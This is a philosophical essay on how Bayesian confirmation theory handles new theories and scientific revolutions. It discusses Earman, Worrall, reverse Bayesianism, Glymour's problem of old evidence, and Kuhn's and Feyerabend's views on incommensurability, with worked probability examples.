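Earman thought that background knowledge matters mainly because it determines which theories scientists regard as possible. As Worrall explains, if scientists can list the possibilities, or sort them into a finite number of groups, they can use observations to eliminate them one by one. A revolution adds new possibilities, and Earman distinguished mild revolutions from strong ones.

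In a mild revolution, somebody states a theory that scientists would have taken seriously if they had thought of it. They overlooked it because nobody is logically omniscient, which would mean knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs and seeing every theory that one's concepts can express. Kepler's ellipses might be an example, since Greek geometers had studied the ellipse and any astronomer could have understood the proposal. In a strong revolution, the hypothesis space (the set of theories over which scientists spread their probability) has to change before it can contain the new theory. The move from classical to relativistic physics is the usual candidate.

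Conditionalization fails in both cases for the same reason. The probability of T given E is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of E. If T is not in the hypothesis space, the probability that both are true is undefined. Earman called conditionalizing on the news that somebody has just proposed T "literally nonsensical". The scientist would have needed a probability for that news, and therefore for T, before anyone had formulated T. Treating the missing probability as zero doesn't help, because conditionalization can't raise a probability of zero.

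Scientists therefore have to redistribute their probabilities in some other way. They know many experimental and theoretical results that bear on the new theory, but Earman thought that no formal rule determines how to use them. He called the process arational rather than irrational, because scientists support the probabilities they choose with plausibility arguments, like the geometrical one for the inverse-square law of gravity. He described such arguments as an art form that nobody had yet classified. Earman located Kuhn's personal factors in this reassignment of probabilities after a revolution, whereas Salmon had put them in the priors that scientists bring to a debate.

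Worrall thinks this concedes too much to Kuhn. He objects that if an argument's plausibility varies from person to person, talk of reasons hides a large element of relativism, and if plausibility is objective, philosophers should be looking for the principles behind it. He moves a little too quickly here, since physicists could all agree that an argument has some force and still disagree about how much. But Earman does not say how much they can disagree before one of them is making a mistake, which is what Worrall wants to know.

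### Could everyone have had the same list?

Worrall also questions whether revolutions change the hypothesis space. He suggests that Bayesians simply idealize and treat both sides as having had every theory in mind from the start. A revolution is then ordinary conditionalization, in which the old theory's probability falls and the new one's rises.

Bayesians already idealize in a similar way. The laws of probability require a person to be certain of every logical truth. Worrall imagines one built out of 38 simple sentences. A truth table for it would have about 275 billion rows, so a person might live her whole life without recognizing that it is true. Bayesians still say that her degree of belief in it should be 1, and Worrall thinks they are right. He adds that Earman himself overrides psychology when it suits him, because some scientists are certain of their favourite theories and Earman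 says they ought not to be.

Earman also makes concessions that help Worrall. He admits that the line between mild and strong revolutions is blurred, "perhaps hopelessly so", and he insists that afterwards one can usually describe even the strongest revolution in terms that cover both theories. If a historian can put both theories into one hypothesis space, Worrall sees no reason why a Bayesian should not do so from the beginning.

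Worrall's historical examples support him to different degrees, and Copernicus's is the clearest. Aristarchus had proposed a moving earth, and Ptolemy's followers understood the idea and thought it false. Versions of the wave theory of light, by Robert Hooke, Christiaan Huygens and Leonhard Euler, had also existed for at least a century and a half before Fresnel. Most of Darwin's contemporaries accepted that species had evolved and argued about the mechanism, which Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at independently. In these cases scientists had opinions about something close to the new theory before the revolution, so a Bayesian who assigns them a prior is inventing little.

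The revolutions in twentieth-century physics are harder cases. Worrall points out that Henri Poincaré arguably discovered special relativity at the same time as Einstein, and that some accounts derive relativity's axioms from new experimental results and principles that physicists already accepted. The philosopher John Norton has made a similar argument about the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts. Worrall infers that these theories were never outside the space of possibilities. But a theory can be deducible from accepted principles without anyone having thought of it. A logically omniscient physicist would have thought of it, which makes the revolution mild in Earman's sense, but Earman held that conditionalization fails in mild revolutions too.

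The comparison with logical truths also has a weakness. When a person overlooks a logical truth, Bayesians know what her degree of belief should have been, but nobody knows what a physicist's degree of belief in general relativity should have been in 1850. Gelman and Shalizi object to priors for unstated paradigms for much the same reason.

An idealized hypothesis space would also give the wrong dates for changes in belief. A physicist who already knew general relativity and all its consequences would have raised its probability in 1859, when Le Verrier published the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but real physicists did so in 1915 or later. Worrall's idealization can still help a historian judge how well the evidence supported a theory at a given date, but it leaves out the appearance of a new theory, which Earman was trying to describe.

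### Making room for the new theory

If the new theory does need a probability, that probability has to come from the other hypotheses. Suppose a scientist gives theory 1 a probability of 0.6, theory 2 a probability of 0.2, and the catch-all the remaining 0.2. Someone then proposes a third theory, and she decides to give it 0.15. She could take all of this from the catch-all, on the grounds that the new theory was one of the unknown theories it included. Or she could treat the new theory as a possibility she had not allowed for, and multiply all three existing probabilities by 0.85.

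| Hypothesis | Before | New theory taken from the catch-all | Everything else shrunk in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Theory 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| New theory | none | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Catch-all | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The second method can also be reasonable, even though the catch-all already covers every rival to theories 1 and 2, because the scientist may have given the catch-all too little probability. This method raises her probability that both old theories are false from 0.20 to 0.32, which makes sense if she realizes from the new theory that her list was much less complete than she had supposed.

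In practice, the first method also puts later theories at a disadvantage merely because they are late, unless the scientist moves more probability into the catch-all. The new theory took three quarters of the catch-all's probability. If the next theory does the same, it gets 0.0375, and the one after that gets less than 0.01.

Neither method explains why the new theory should get a probability of 0.15, and Earman thought no formal rule could supply that number. A colleague who gave the theory 0.01 would need evidence about seventeen times as strong to become equally confident in it.

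Both methods do keep theory 1 three times as probable as theory 2. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø made this into a general rule in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. Write P for a person's probabilities before she becomes aware of a new possibility, and P⁺ for her probabilities afterwards. For any two of her old hypotheses A and B,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Reverse Bayesianism is named for its similarity to conditionalization. When evidence rules out some hypotheses, conditionalization removes them and keeps the ratios among the probabilities of the rest. Reverse Bayesianism keeps the ratios among the probabilities of the existing hypotheses when new ones are added. If the scientist in the last column later learned that the new theory was false, she would divide the other probabilities by 0.85 and recover her original ones.

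Karni and Vierø derived the rule while studying people who discover new consequences of their actions. They assumed that a person's preferences, conditional on the possibilities she already knew about, should not change when she learns of others. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, extended the model to discoveries that also rule out some of the old possibilities. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) mentions that another person may reveal a possibility for strategic reasons. A listener who knows this may learn something from the speaker's choice to mention it.

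### When the ratios should change

Reverse Bayesianism is appealing because a new possibility is often irrelevant to the choice between two old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of someone wondering what film her local cinema is showing. She thinks it is twice as likely to be German as French, and has considered only thrillers and comedies. She then remembers that it might be a drama. This gives her no obvious reason to change how likely she thinks German is relative to French.

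They distinguish two ways awareness can grow. Remembering dramas is an expansion because it adds a possibility incompatible with the old ones. A refinement divides the old possibilities more finely. For instance, the filmgoer might realize that the film's language could be easy or difficult.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that the ratios should sometimes change in both cases. The cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so once the filmgoer thinks about the level of language, she expects it to be easy. She also associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she first thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. She now thinks the language has an 80 percent chance of being easy, and gives a thriller a probability of 0.7 if it is and 0.4 if it isn't. Her new probability for a thriller is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, although she has received no new information about the film.

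Their scientific example concerns special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists had views about whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. Learning of Einstein's theory, and then accepting it, changed how probable they thought each answer was. This example is less clean than the cinema example, since accepting a theory is more than becoming aware of it. In a more convincing case of expansion, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. Just hearing of this possibility should lower the probability he gives to an affair relative to the probability he gives to an ordinary friendship.

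A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that in these cases the person first becomes aware of the new possibility, keeping the old ratios between probabilities, and then revises those ratios. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing prompts the revision, since she learns nothing between the two steps. A defender could also say that the old statements have changed their meaning, so the rule no longer applies to them. But if every new theory changes the meaning of the old ones, the rule will apply to almost nothing. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses should stay the same only if the new possibility is irrelevant to the choice between them.

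Even this may not be enough. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and gives a probability of 0.5 to its being Bob and 0.5 to its being the landlord. Bob is the only tenant she knows of, so she also gives 0.5 to the singer being a tenant. She then realizes there may be a second tenant. Under reverse Bayesianism, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, which leaves zero probability that the singer is the second tenant.

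The guest should presumably keep Bob and the landlord equal. She might give each of them 0.4 and the second tenant 0.2, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant to 0.6. The same approach would be wrong for someone about to see a fair coin tossed, who gives heads and tails 0.5 each and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. If she then finds out that some coins have Stonehenge on that side instead, it would be absurd to lower heads to 0.4, because the coin is fair. She should keep heads at 0.5 and divide the other half, perhaps giving the lion 0.3 and Stonehenge 0.2.

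The two cases have the same logical structure and starting probabilities, so Mahtani infers that no purely formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism can handle both. A restriction that Steele and Stefánsson proposed elsewhere allows the right answer for the flat but gives the wrong one for the coin.

The same choice comes up when someone proposes a new version of a paradigm. Suppose a physicist around 1820 gives the particle and wave theories of light a probability of 0.5 each, and has only thought of light waves as vibrating along their direction of travel. Fresnel then suggests that they vibrate across it. She might treat this like the second tenant and raise the wave theory as a whole to 0.6. Or she might treat it like Stonehenge, keeping the wave theory at 0.5 and dividing that between its two versions. She has to decide whether her original 0.5 applied to the wave theory in general or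 only to the version she knew, which she may never have considered.

Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they are not consciously considering. A first-time guest in what looks like shared housing would be only mildly surprised to meet a second tenant, while an old friend of the household would be astonished. Neither had thought of the possibility, so the difference must come from something already in their minds. If these attitudes are probabilities, ordinary conditionalization may explain how their opinions change. This works for tenants and coins, but Mahtani does not try to extend it to radically new concepts. A physicist in 1850 would have needed long instruction to understand general relativity, and it is unclear whether she had any disposition to bet on it.

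### Recent proposals

Philosophers and economists have responded to these counterexamples in different ways. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process into two stages. A person first revises her picture of what the possibilities are and how they relate, then extends her probabilities to the new picture. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases belong to the first stage, so philosophers need a theory of that stage before they can state a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second. This seems right about the physicist in 1820, who has to settle how Fresnel's proposal relates to the wave theory before she can use any rule about ratios.

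de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox view that a person's probabilities cover everything from the beginning, so that becoming aware of a possibility only divides up what was already there. Many philosophers reject this view because it relies on catch-alls, which they consider defective. Steele and Stefánsson, for example, doubt that a person can make sense of "none of the above" when she has no idea what else there is. De Canson argues that this objection fails. Steele and Stefánsson allow that a person may have a catch-all in mind, but do not think that rationality obviously requires her to.

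Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, considers a person who is slightly unsure which prior to use. She gives each of several priors a second-order probability and acts on the one she trusts most. When she becomes aware of something new, she updates all of them by reverse Bayesianism, but she may then trust a different prior most. To an observer, she seems to have broken the rule, since the ratios she acts on have changed. This could partly explain why the astronomer stopped taking Aristotle's physics for granted when he considered Copernicus's theory. He may have had some doubts about his prior all along, and considering the new theory led him to act on a different one. On this account, however, he can only switch to a prior that he already had.

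An agent can also prepare for discoveries that she can't describe. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models someone who knows that her understanding of cause and effect may be incomplete. She assigns a probability to encountering something she can't explain and a value to learning from it, without specifying what the world would then be like. In the model, the prospect of a discovery influences her only when she expects little from the options she understands. Similarly, scientists in Kuhn's account look for a new paradigm mainly when the old one is doing badly. But the model doesn't specify what she should believe about the discovery once she has made it.

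Nearly all Bayesians accept conditionalization as the rule for responding to new evidence, but they have no agreed rule for responding to a new theory. One reason is that the arguments for conditionalization rely on plans or bets made in advance, and nobody can offer a bet on a theory that no one has stated. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew examined whether these arguments could also support a rule for new possibilities. He found that arguments which all support the same rule for new evidence lead to different conclusions about new possibilities.

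### How open can a mind be?

Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism is a detailed attempt to apply such rules to science. When a new theory appears, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios between the old theories' probabilities the same. This supplements conditionalization as a second way of updating. It also lets scientists ask how well the new theory accounts for evidence they already have, so old results can count in its favour.

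Sterkenburg and De Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found that this freedom removes the guarantee that a Bayesian whose list includes the true theory will converge on it, because people may keep proposing false theories made to fit the existing data.

For example, after twenty tosses of a fair coin, someone might propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence and will land heads from now on. This theory gives the twenty results a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives them about one in a million. Even if the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against the new theory, they end up about 1,000 to 1 in its favor. The next tails will refute it, but someone can then propose another theory that fits all the tosses so far. If this never stops, the true hypothesis may never permanently remain the most probable.

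Sterkenburg and De Heide's remedy is to stop new theories from gaining support from old data. They treat a new theory as if it had given past results the same probability that the scientist did, so it can gain support only by predicting future results better. They also limit its prior. This restores a version of the guarantee, but in 1915 it would have meant ignoring Mercury's orbit, which was then Einstein's best evidence for general relativity.

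Most physicists would not accept this for general relativity. Einstein had not adjusted his theory to fit Mercury in the way that the coin theory was adjusted to fit the tosses, and a Bayesian could account for this difference by giving theories adjusted to fit the data very low priors. The coin theory is one of about a million equally arbitrary theories, each specifying a different sequence of twenty results. If a modest prior is divided equally among them, the one that fits has no advantage over the hypothesis that the coin is fair. However, nobody can list the alternatives to general relativity in this way, so judging whether a new theory has been adjusted to fit the data again depends on arguments about plausibility.

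### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Ordinary conditionalization also has trouble with the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. In *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, the philosopher Clark Glymour (1980) noted that scientists often argue for new theories from evidence they have long had. Copernicus used centuries of astronomical observations, and Newton used Kepler's laws. Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which had been known for more than fifty years. Other physicists found this very persuasive. Glymour thinks it a fair guess that without this result the British would not have sent their expedition to observe the eclipse of 1919.

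By the Bayesian rule, the argument should not have persuaded anyone. In 1915 physicists were already certain of the evidence E, so P(E) was 1. Something that is certain remains certain if one supposes that a theory T is true, so P(E | T) was 1 too. Bayes's theorem then gives

P(T | E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

The evidence leaves the theory's probability unchanged. If physicists were 99 percent sure of the evidence, the probability of a theory that entailed it would rise only slightly, from 0.15 to about 0.152.

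Glymour rejects some quick replies. One is that general relativity does not entail the exact figure that astronomers measured. But it does entail that the figure lies within a certain range, and physicists were just as sure of that. Another is that an ideal Bayesian would have thought of general relativity long before 1915 and raised its probability when the evidence arrived. That is true, but Bayesians want to explain how actual scientists reason by assuming that good scientists are roughly like ideal Bayesians, and in this common form of scientific argument they are not.

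### What would they have believed?

A more promising answer is to ask how probable the evidence would have been if physicists had not already known it. People reason about coins in the same way. If a coin lands heads twice and tails once, someone who wants to know whether it is fair uses the probability that these results had before the tosses, rather than giving them a probability of 1 because they have happened.

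The scientist in the earlier example can do the same with her priors of 0.6 and 0.2 for the old theories, 0.15 for the new one and 0.05 for the catch-all. Suppose that without knowing about Mercury she would have given the evidence a probability of 0.05 on each of the old theories, and that the new theory entails it. The products of priors and likelihoods are then 0.03, 0.01 and 0.15. Nobody knows the catch-all's likelihood, so its product could be anything from 0 to 0.05. The new theory's probability therefore rises from 0.15 to between 0.63 and 0.79, which fits how physicists reacted.

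Glymour says that some Bayesians implicitly calculate the probability of the evidence from the older theories alone. In this case that would be 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. Dividing 0.15 by 0.04 would then give the new theory a probability of 3.75, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

It is also hard to say what physicists would have believed. Their confidence in the anomaly grew gradually, whereas a coin toss happens at a definite moment. Around 1890, Simon Newcomb used better values for the planets' masses and got a substantially larger figure than Le Verrier had. Both men had approximated an infinite series by its first few terms without proving that this was safe, so the whole anomaly might have been a mathematical error. Eric Doolittle ruled this out in 1912 by getting almost the same figure as Newcomb with a different method. It is unclear whether a physicist in 1915 should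 go back to before Doolittle's result or before Le Verrier's.

Going back to a time before the evidence was known can also bring in unwanted beliefs. Glymour imagines that astronomers had measured the bending of starlight by the sun around 1900. To judge how strongly this supported general relativity, someone might later ask how probable the bending seemed to nineteenth-century physicists. But many of them would have expected some bending for reasons of their own. Johann Georg von Soldner had derived a value from Newton's principles in 1801. Such estimates would also require a lot of historical knowledge, which most scientists who judge theories by old evidence don't have.

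Glymour suggests a procedure that keeps the probabilities coherent. The physicist lowers her probability for the evidence to what it would have been in the past, adjusts her other beliefs by Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, and then conditionalizes on the evidence again. But Jeffrey's rule does not change any probability conditional on the evidence, so the last step undoes the first. If she starts with 0.15 for general relativity and lowers the evidence to 0.2, her probability for the theory falls to 0.03. When she becomes certain of the evidence again, it returns to 0.15, so she learns how much of her confidence depends on the evidence from Mercury without becoming more confident.

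This result is less disappointing if the 0.15 already took Mercury into account. Physicists who heard of general relativity late in 1915 already knew about the anomaly when they first gave the theory a probability, and many soon learned that the theory explained it. On Earman's account, they would have used this knowledge to set the theory's initial probability. Old evidence can then support a new theory without raising a probability that the theory already had. However, this means that some of the best evidence for a new paradigm enters through a step that Earman said had no formal rule.

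### Learning what a theory implies

Another answer is that physicists did learn something new in 1915. They already knew how Mercury moves, but they had not known that general relativity implies this motion. A logically omniscient person would have known this as soon as she understood the theory. Real physicists needed Einstein's calculation, and they could conditionalize on its result.

Suppose a physicist has studied general relativity but does not know what it implies for the precession of Mercury's orbit. She gives the theory a probability of 0.15. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it will turn out to imply the observed precession without further assumptions if it is true, but only a 0.05 chance if it is false, because a false theory would match the observation only by luck. When she sees a calculation showing that the theory does imply it, her probability for the theory rises to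 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.0425), or about 0.74. This explains why the calculation was exciting even though the observation was old.

Daniel Garber developed this approach in 1983. *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017) lists some of the later work, including a new version by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson (2015) and Howson's reply, "Putting on the Garber Style? Better Not" (2017).

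The approach requires Bayesians to give up logical omniscience, at least partly. If a physicist may be unsure what her theory implies, the laws of probability no longer settle all her beliefs about logic, and Bayesians have to explain which logical mistakes are still irrational. The approach also conflicts with Worrall's reply to Earman, which defended a common hypothesis space by pointing out that Bayesians already assume logical omniscience. A Bayesian who uses this defence for new theories can't also say that physicists were reasonably ignorant of what general relativity implied.

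The approach also doesn't cover every case. A student today may first hear of general relativity in a lecture that begins with the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. She has no probability for the theory before she learns that it explains the anomaly, so the explanation can't raise that probability. She will still regard the anomaly as evidence for the theory, and she is surely right to do so.

Glymour agrees that what matters is the discovery of a connection between the theory and the evidence, but he denies that the connection can be mere implication. If general relativity implies the motion of Mercury, so does general relativity combined with any other claim, such as that the number of stars is even. Yet the motion of Mercury is evidence for general relativity and has no bearing on the number of stars. A Bayesian can reply that the combined theory starts out less probable than general relativity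 alone and never overtakes it, and that the evidence doesn't make the claim about the stars any more probable. This answers the example, but Glymour also has a broader complaint. He argues that scientists who disagree sharply about a new theory's probability usually agree about which observations are relevant to it, and support their judgements with detailed calculations. He concludes that evidence bears on a theory because of how the two are structured, and that degrees of belief are at best a by-product.

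## Rival paradigms without a shared language

Glymour thought scientists who disagree sharply about a new theory usually agree about which observations are relevant to it. Kuhn doubted that this holds across a scientific revolution. In 1962 he borrowed the word "incommensurable" from geometry, where the side and diagonal of a square have no common measure because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. He thought rival paradigms also lack a common measure. Salmon admitted that his attempt to reconcile Kuhn with Bayes left this issue open.

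The issue matters because a scientist can compare two theories by Bayes's theorem only if both belong to the same set of propositions over which she spreads her probability, and if the same statement of the evidence has a likelihood on each. Kuhn's original idea combined differences in scientists' standards, in what they observe and in what their words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes how he and his commentators later separated these differences. The separation helps because each kind of difference affects a Bayesian comparison differently.

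### Standards and lost problems

After a revolution, scientists may stop asking questions that the old paradigm had answered. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. When physicists accepted Newton's theory, they dropped the whirlpools Descartes had used to explain gravity and dismissed the demand for a mechanism as unscientific. General relativity later revived the question and answered it. Chemists who gave up phlogiston lost its explanation of why metals are so alike.

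A Bayesian has to keep counting evidence that the old theory explained and the new one does not. Suppose that the weights of substances in reactions favour the oxygen theory by 10 to 1, that the likeness of metals favours the phlogiston theory by 4 to 1, and that the two are independent given either theory. Together they favour the oxygen theory by 2.5 to 1. A chemist who decides that chemistry no longer needs to explain the likeness of metals gets 10 to 1 instead. Most Bayesians would say that she has overstated the case for oxygen, because they think a person should use all the evidence she has. Kuhn would say that her community has changed its view of what chemistry is, and that no higher authority can overrule it.

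The oxygen theory did not explain why metals are alike, but it did not imply that they should differ either, so a chemist who accepted it could still think their likeness fairly probable for reasons unrelated to burning. The more probable she thought it, the less the lost explanation would count against the oxygen theory.

New standards can also change scientists' priors and make them care about different things besides probability. But people who disagree about whether gravity needs a mechanism can still understand each other's theories and describe the same orbits, so both requirements for a Bayesian comparison are still met. Kuhn later put a limit on how far standards can vary. According to Nola and Sankey, he seems to have come to think that principles of method follow from what the word "science" means. On that view, people who cared nothing for accuracy would not be doing science, so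 they would not count as having different scientific standards.

### What scientists see

Kuhn's most dramatic claims were about observation. He compared a revolution to a gestalt switch, as when someone looking at a drawing of a duck suddenly sees a rabbit, although the drawing has not changed. Drawing on experiments in the psychology of perception, he argued that training shapes what scientists see, and that after a revolution they work in a different world. Lavoisier, for example, saw oxygen where Priestley had seen "dephlogisticated air", or air without its phlogiston.

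If scientists conditionalize on descriptions like these, likelihoods become useless. The phlogiston theory gives zero probability to the statement that a sample gave off oxygen, as Lavoisier understood the word, because that theory includes no such substance, and the oxygen theory gives zero probability to the statement that the sample gave off air without its phlogiston. Each chemist would therefore become certain of his own theory after a single experiment.

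The two sides also cannot compare probabilities if each uses its own description of the evidence. Suppose a follower of Aristotle reports only that a dropped stone fell, which he had thought 99 percent probable. A Newtonian reports that it fell 4.9 metres in the first second, to within a few centimetres, which he had thought 90 percent probable. Comparing these figures would wrongly favour Aristotle by 99 to 90, because a more detailed description is harder for any theory to get right. If the Aristotelian would have given the detailed report a probability of only 2 percent, that report favours Newton by 45 to 1.

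Paul Feyerabend, who popularised the idea of incommensurability in the same year as Kuhn, thought that rival theories give different meanings to even a report as simple as "the ball fell down". To an Aristotelian, it means that the ball moved towards its natural place, while to a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the earth's centre of mass. Feyerabend concluded that predictions from two such theories can neither agree nor contradict each other.

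He nevertheless believed in crucial experiments. His example was Brownian motion, the irregular jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, which Einstein predicted from the kinetic theory and which counted against an older theory of heat that made no use of molecules. A Bayesian would add that the jiggling favours the kinetic theory only if it was less probable on the older one. Comparing the two probabilities requires a description of the jiggling that both theories can use, and one was available because anyone with a microscope and a clock could record how far a particle moved in a minute.

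### From gestalt switches to kinds

Kuhn spent the last decade of his life on a book meant to improve his account of incommensurability. He died in 1996 before finishing it, and the chapters he had drafted appeared in *The Last Writings of Thomas S. Kuhn* (2022). Bojana Mladenović's *Editor's Introduction* to the volume describes how far he had moved from the gestalt switches of 1962. By then he thought incommensurability was common but local, affecting small groups of related words while the rest of the language stayed the same.

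He had also come to think that he had confused the historian's point of view with that of the scientists who live through a revolution. A historian who reads Aristotle's physics finds passages that look like nonsense, because the word translated as "motion" covers growth and other kinds of change as well as movement from place to place. But scientists who live through a revolution have had the same training and can always understand what their opponents are saying. The change looks swift and complete only from a great historical distance. This is a large concession to Bayesians, because they mainly try to describe how the people involved should reason.

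The remaining problem concerned classification, and Kuhn set it out in a 1990 lecture, *The Road Since Structure*. Words such as "dog", "gold" and "planet" sort things into kinds. Two such words can apply to the same thing only if one kind includes the other, as mammals include dogs. Kuhn called this the no-overlap principle. When naturalists came across the platypus, which lays eggs but suckles its young, they had to redraw some of their categories rather than simply invent another word.

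The platypus is also a problem for conditionalization. Suppose a naturalist thinks that mammals, by definition, don't lay eggs. He gives a probability of zero to the statement that a mammal has laid one, so to update on that statement with Bayes's theorem he would have to divide by zero. He has to change his categories before he can update on what he has found.

"Planet" was one of Kuhn's favourite examples. For Ptolemy, the planets were the sun, the moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, which all wander among the fixed stars. For Copernicus, the earth was a planet and the sun was not, and on the usual account the moon became a satellite. The two kinds share five members, but neither includes the other. Kuhn concluded that Ptolemy's vocabulary cannot express the Copernican claim that planets travel around the sun. In that vocabulary, the sentence would imply that the sun travels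 around itself.

Kuhn compared this to the English sentence "the cat sat on the mat", which has no exact French equivalent because French divides floor coverings differently. A French speaker must decide whether the mat was a *tapis*, a *paillasson* or a *carpette*. Kuhn says the speaker can still find a suitable sentence for any particular cat and mat. An astronomer can do the same by saying that Mercury, Venus, the earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn travel around the sun. A follower of Ptolemy could understand this, think it false and give it a low probability. He would miss only the generalisation that all planets travel around the sun, which also covers planets not yet discovered.

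Copernicans may not have used "planet" in quite the way Kuhn supposed. *Moons Are Planets* (2021) argues that scientists of the Copernican period still counted moons as planets because of the features the two shared, and that the idea that a moon is not a planet came from the general public about two centuries later.

Kuhn's later theory also gives revolutions a different outcome, which he compared to the formation of new species. One scientific field splits into several, each with its own vocabulary, or a new field such as molecular biology forms between two old ones. Scientists in separate fields don't have to choose between their theories, so a Bayesian has no rival theories to compare. This account is plausible for molecular biology but doesn't fit the Copernican revolution, since astronomers did not divide into Ptolemaic and Copernican specialties.

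Li Xia of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is harsher about the theory of kinds in the review *一场值得尊敬的失败* ("A failure worthy of respect", 2026). Li objects that even if ducks, geese and swans do not overlap, ducks can be divided into further kinds, and so on without end. This is not a serious difficulty, because Kuhn allows one kind to contain others. Li also maintains that incommensurability is never absolute, which Kuhn had already accepted.

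### Newton's mass and Einstein's

Bayesians face a harder problem with words that people can learn only by learning laws of nature. In *Dubbing and Redubbing* (1990), Kuhn described two ways for a student to learn what Newton meant by "mass". She can use Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to measure mass. A body then has twice the mass of another if the same force accelerates it half as much. She later finds by observation that the gravitational attraction between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses. Or she can use the law of gravity to measure mass, and later find by observation that the second law is true. Students who learn either way agree about the mass of every object and about every law.

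Two physicists who learned the term "mass" from different Newtonian laws differ over which law they could give up. In the 1740s the moon's orbit seemed to turn about twice as fast as Newton's theory implied. A physicist who had learned "mass" from the second law could respond by changing the law of gravity, as the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut briefly proposed before he found that his own approximations had caused the discrepancy. A physicist who had learned it from the law of gravity would have to change the second law instead. In Bayesian terms, each gives a probability of 1 to a different law, so the anomaly makes them disagree for the first time.

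Kuhn thought that most students actually learn from a mixture of examples. Physicists can then revise one law while the others keep the meaning of "mass" in place, but not if too many laws have to change together. He thought this happened with Einstein. For Newton, a body's mass is the same at any speed. In relativity, physicists can distinguish a body's mass at rest, m₀, from a mass m that depends on its speed v:

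m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here c is the speed of light. At eight tenths of c, m is 5/3 of m₀. The earth travels round the sun at about 30 kilometres per second, and at that speed m exceeds m₀ by only five parts in a billion. Textbooks therefore treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's that holds for slow bodies. Kuhn denied that the special case is really Newton's theory, because its equations look like Newton's but their symbols have Einstein's meanings.

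Kuhn also held that a vocabulary gives its users access to the set of possible worlds they can describe, and that Newton's and Einstein's sets have no members in common. Bayesians can picture probability as spread over possible worlds in amounts that add up to 1. If the two theories' worlds belong to separate sets, the probabilities in each set add up to 1 separately, and dividing a probability from one set by a probability from the other makes no sense. Expanding the hypothesis space would not help unless a single vocabulary could describe both sets.

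Kuhn thought combining the vocabularies was possible but peculiar, and compared it to adding the word "grue" to English. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. People can learn the word, but they don't use it to make predictions. Similarly, a modern physicist can learn Newton's terms but has to keep them separate from her own, as historians do.

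The comparison helps Bayesians more than Kuhn intended. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". A Bayesian can put both statements in one set of propositions and give the second a tiny prior. Strange words therefore don't prevent a Bayesian from weighing the two statements against each other, although they may make the result depend more on priors.

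Kuhn was also inconsistent about whether the sets were separate. Earlier in the same essay he wrote that the worlds open to different vocabularies largely overlap. In *The Road Since Structure* he insisted that vocabularies must overlap a great deal, because otherwise scientists could not evaluate a new theory that required new words.

For a Bayesian, the language that rival theories share has to include the terms used to report the evidence. Suppose physicists fire electrons past a magnet at eight tenths of the speed of light. If Newton's mechanics predicts that the magnet will make them land 20 millimetres off centre, Einstein's predicts 12. Both derivations use the word "mass", but the report that the electrons landed 12 millimetres off centre does not. Feyerabend held that "length" also changes its meaning in relativity, but both theories predict the same reading for a ruler at rest in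 the laboratory, so they can still share the report.

### Farmakis's argument

The philosopher Lefteris Farmakis argued in 2008 that Salmon and Earman were wrong to look for a Bayesian reading of Kuhn, because the two accounts are inconsistent. His argument is about observation and goes roughly like this:

1. To compare two theories, a Bayesian needs one statement of the evidence that has a likelihood on each.
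2. The words in that statement must mean the same thing whichever theory one assumes.
3. According to Kuhn, the meanings of the words that scientists use for observations depend on their paradigm.
4. Anyone who compares theories belongs to some scientific community, and there is no neutral vocabulary, even an undiscovered one, that she could use instead.
5. So in a revolution, as Kuhn describes it, there is no statement of the kind that a Bayesian needs.

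This would mean that nobody can accept both accounts, but Bayesians could still be right, since they can reject Kuhn's view of observation. Farmakis also suggested that Salmon's priors have a similar problem, since what counts as a past success may depend on the paradigm.

The argument's force depends on how strongly one reads the third step. Richard Boyd pointed out in 1984 that if observations took their entire meaning from the paradigm, all of them would support it and there could be no crises. Kuhn's account requires anomalies, so it also requires some observations that scientists can describe without assuming their paradigm is right.

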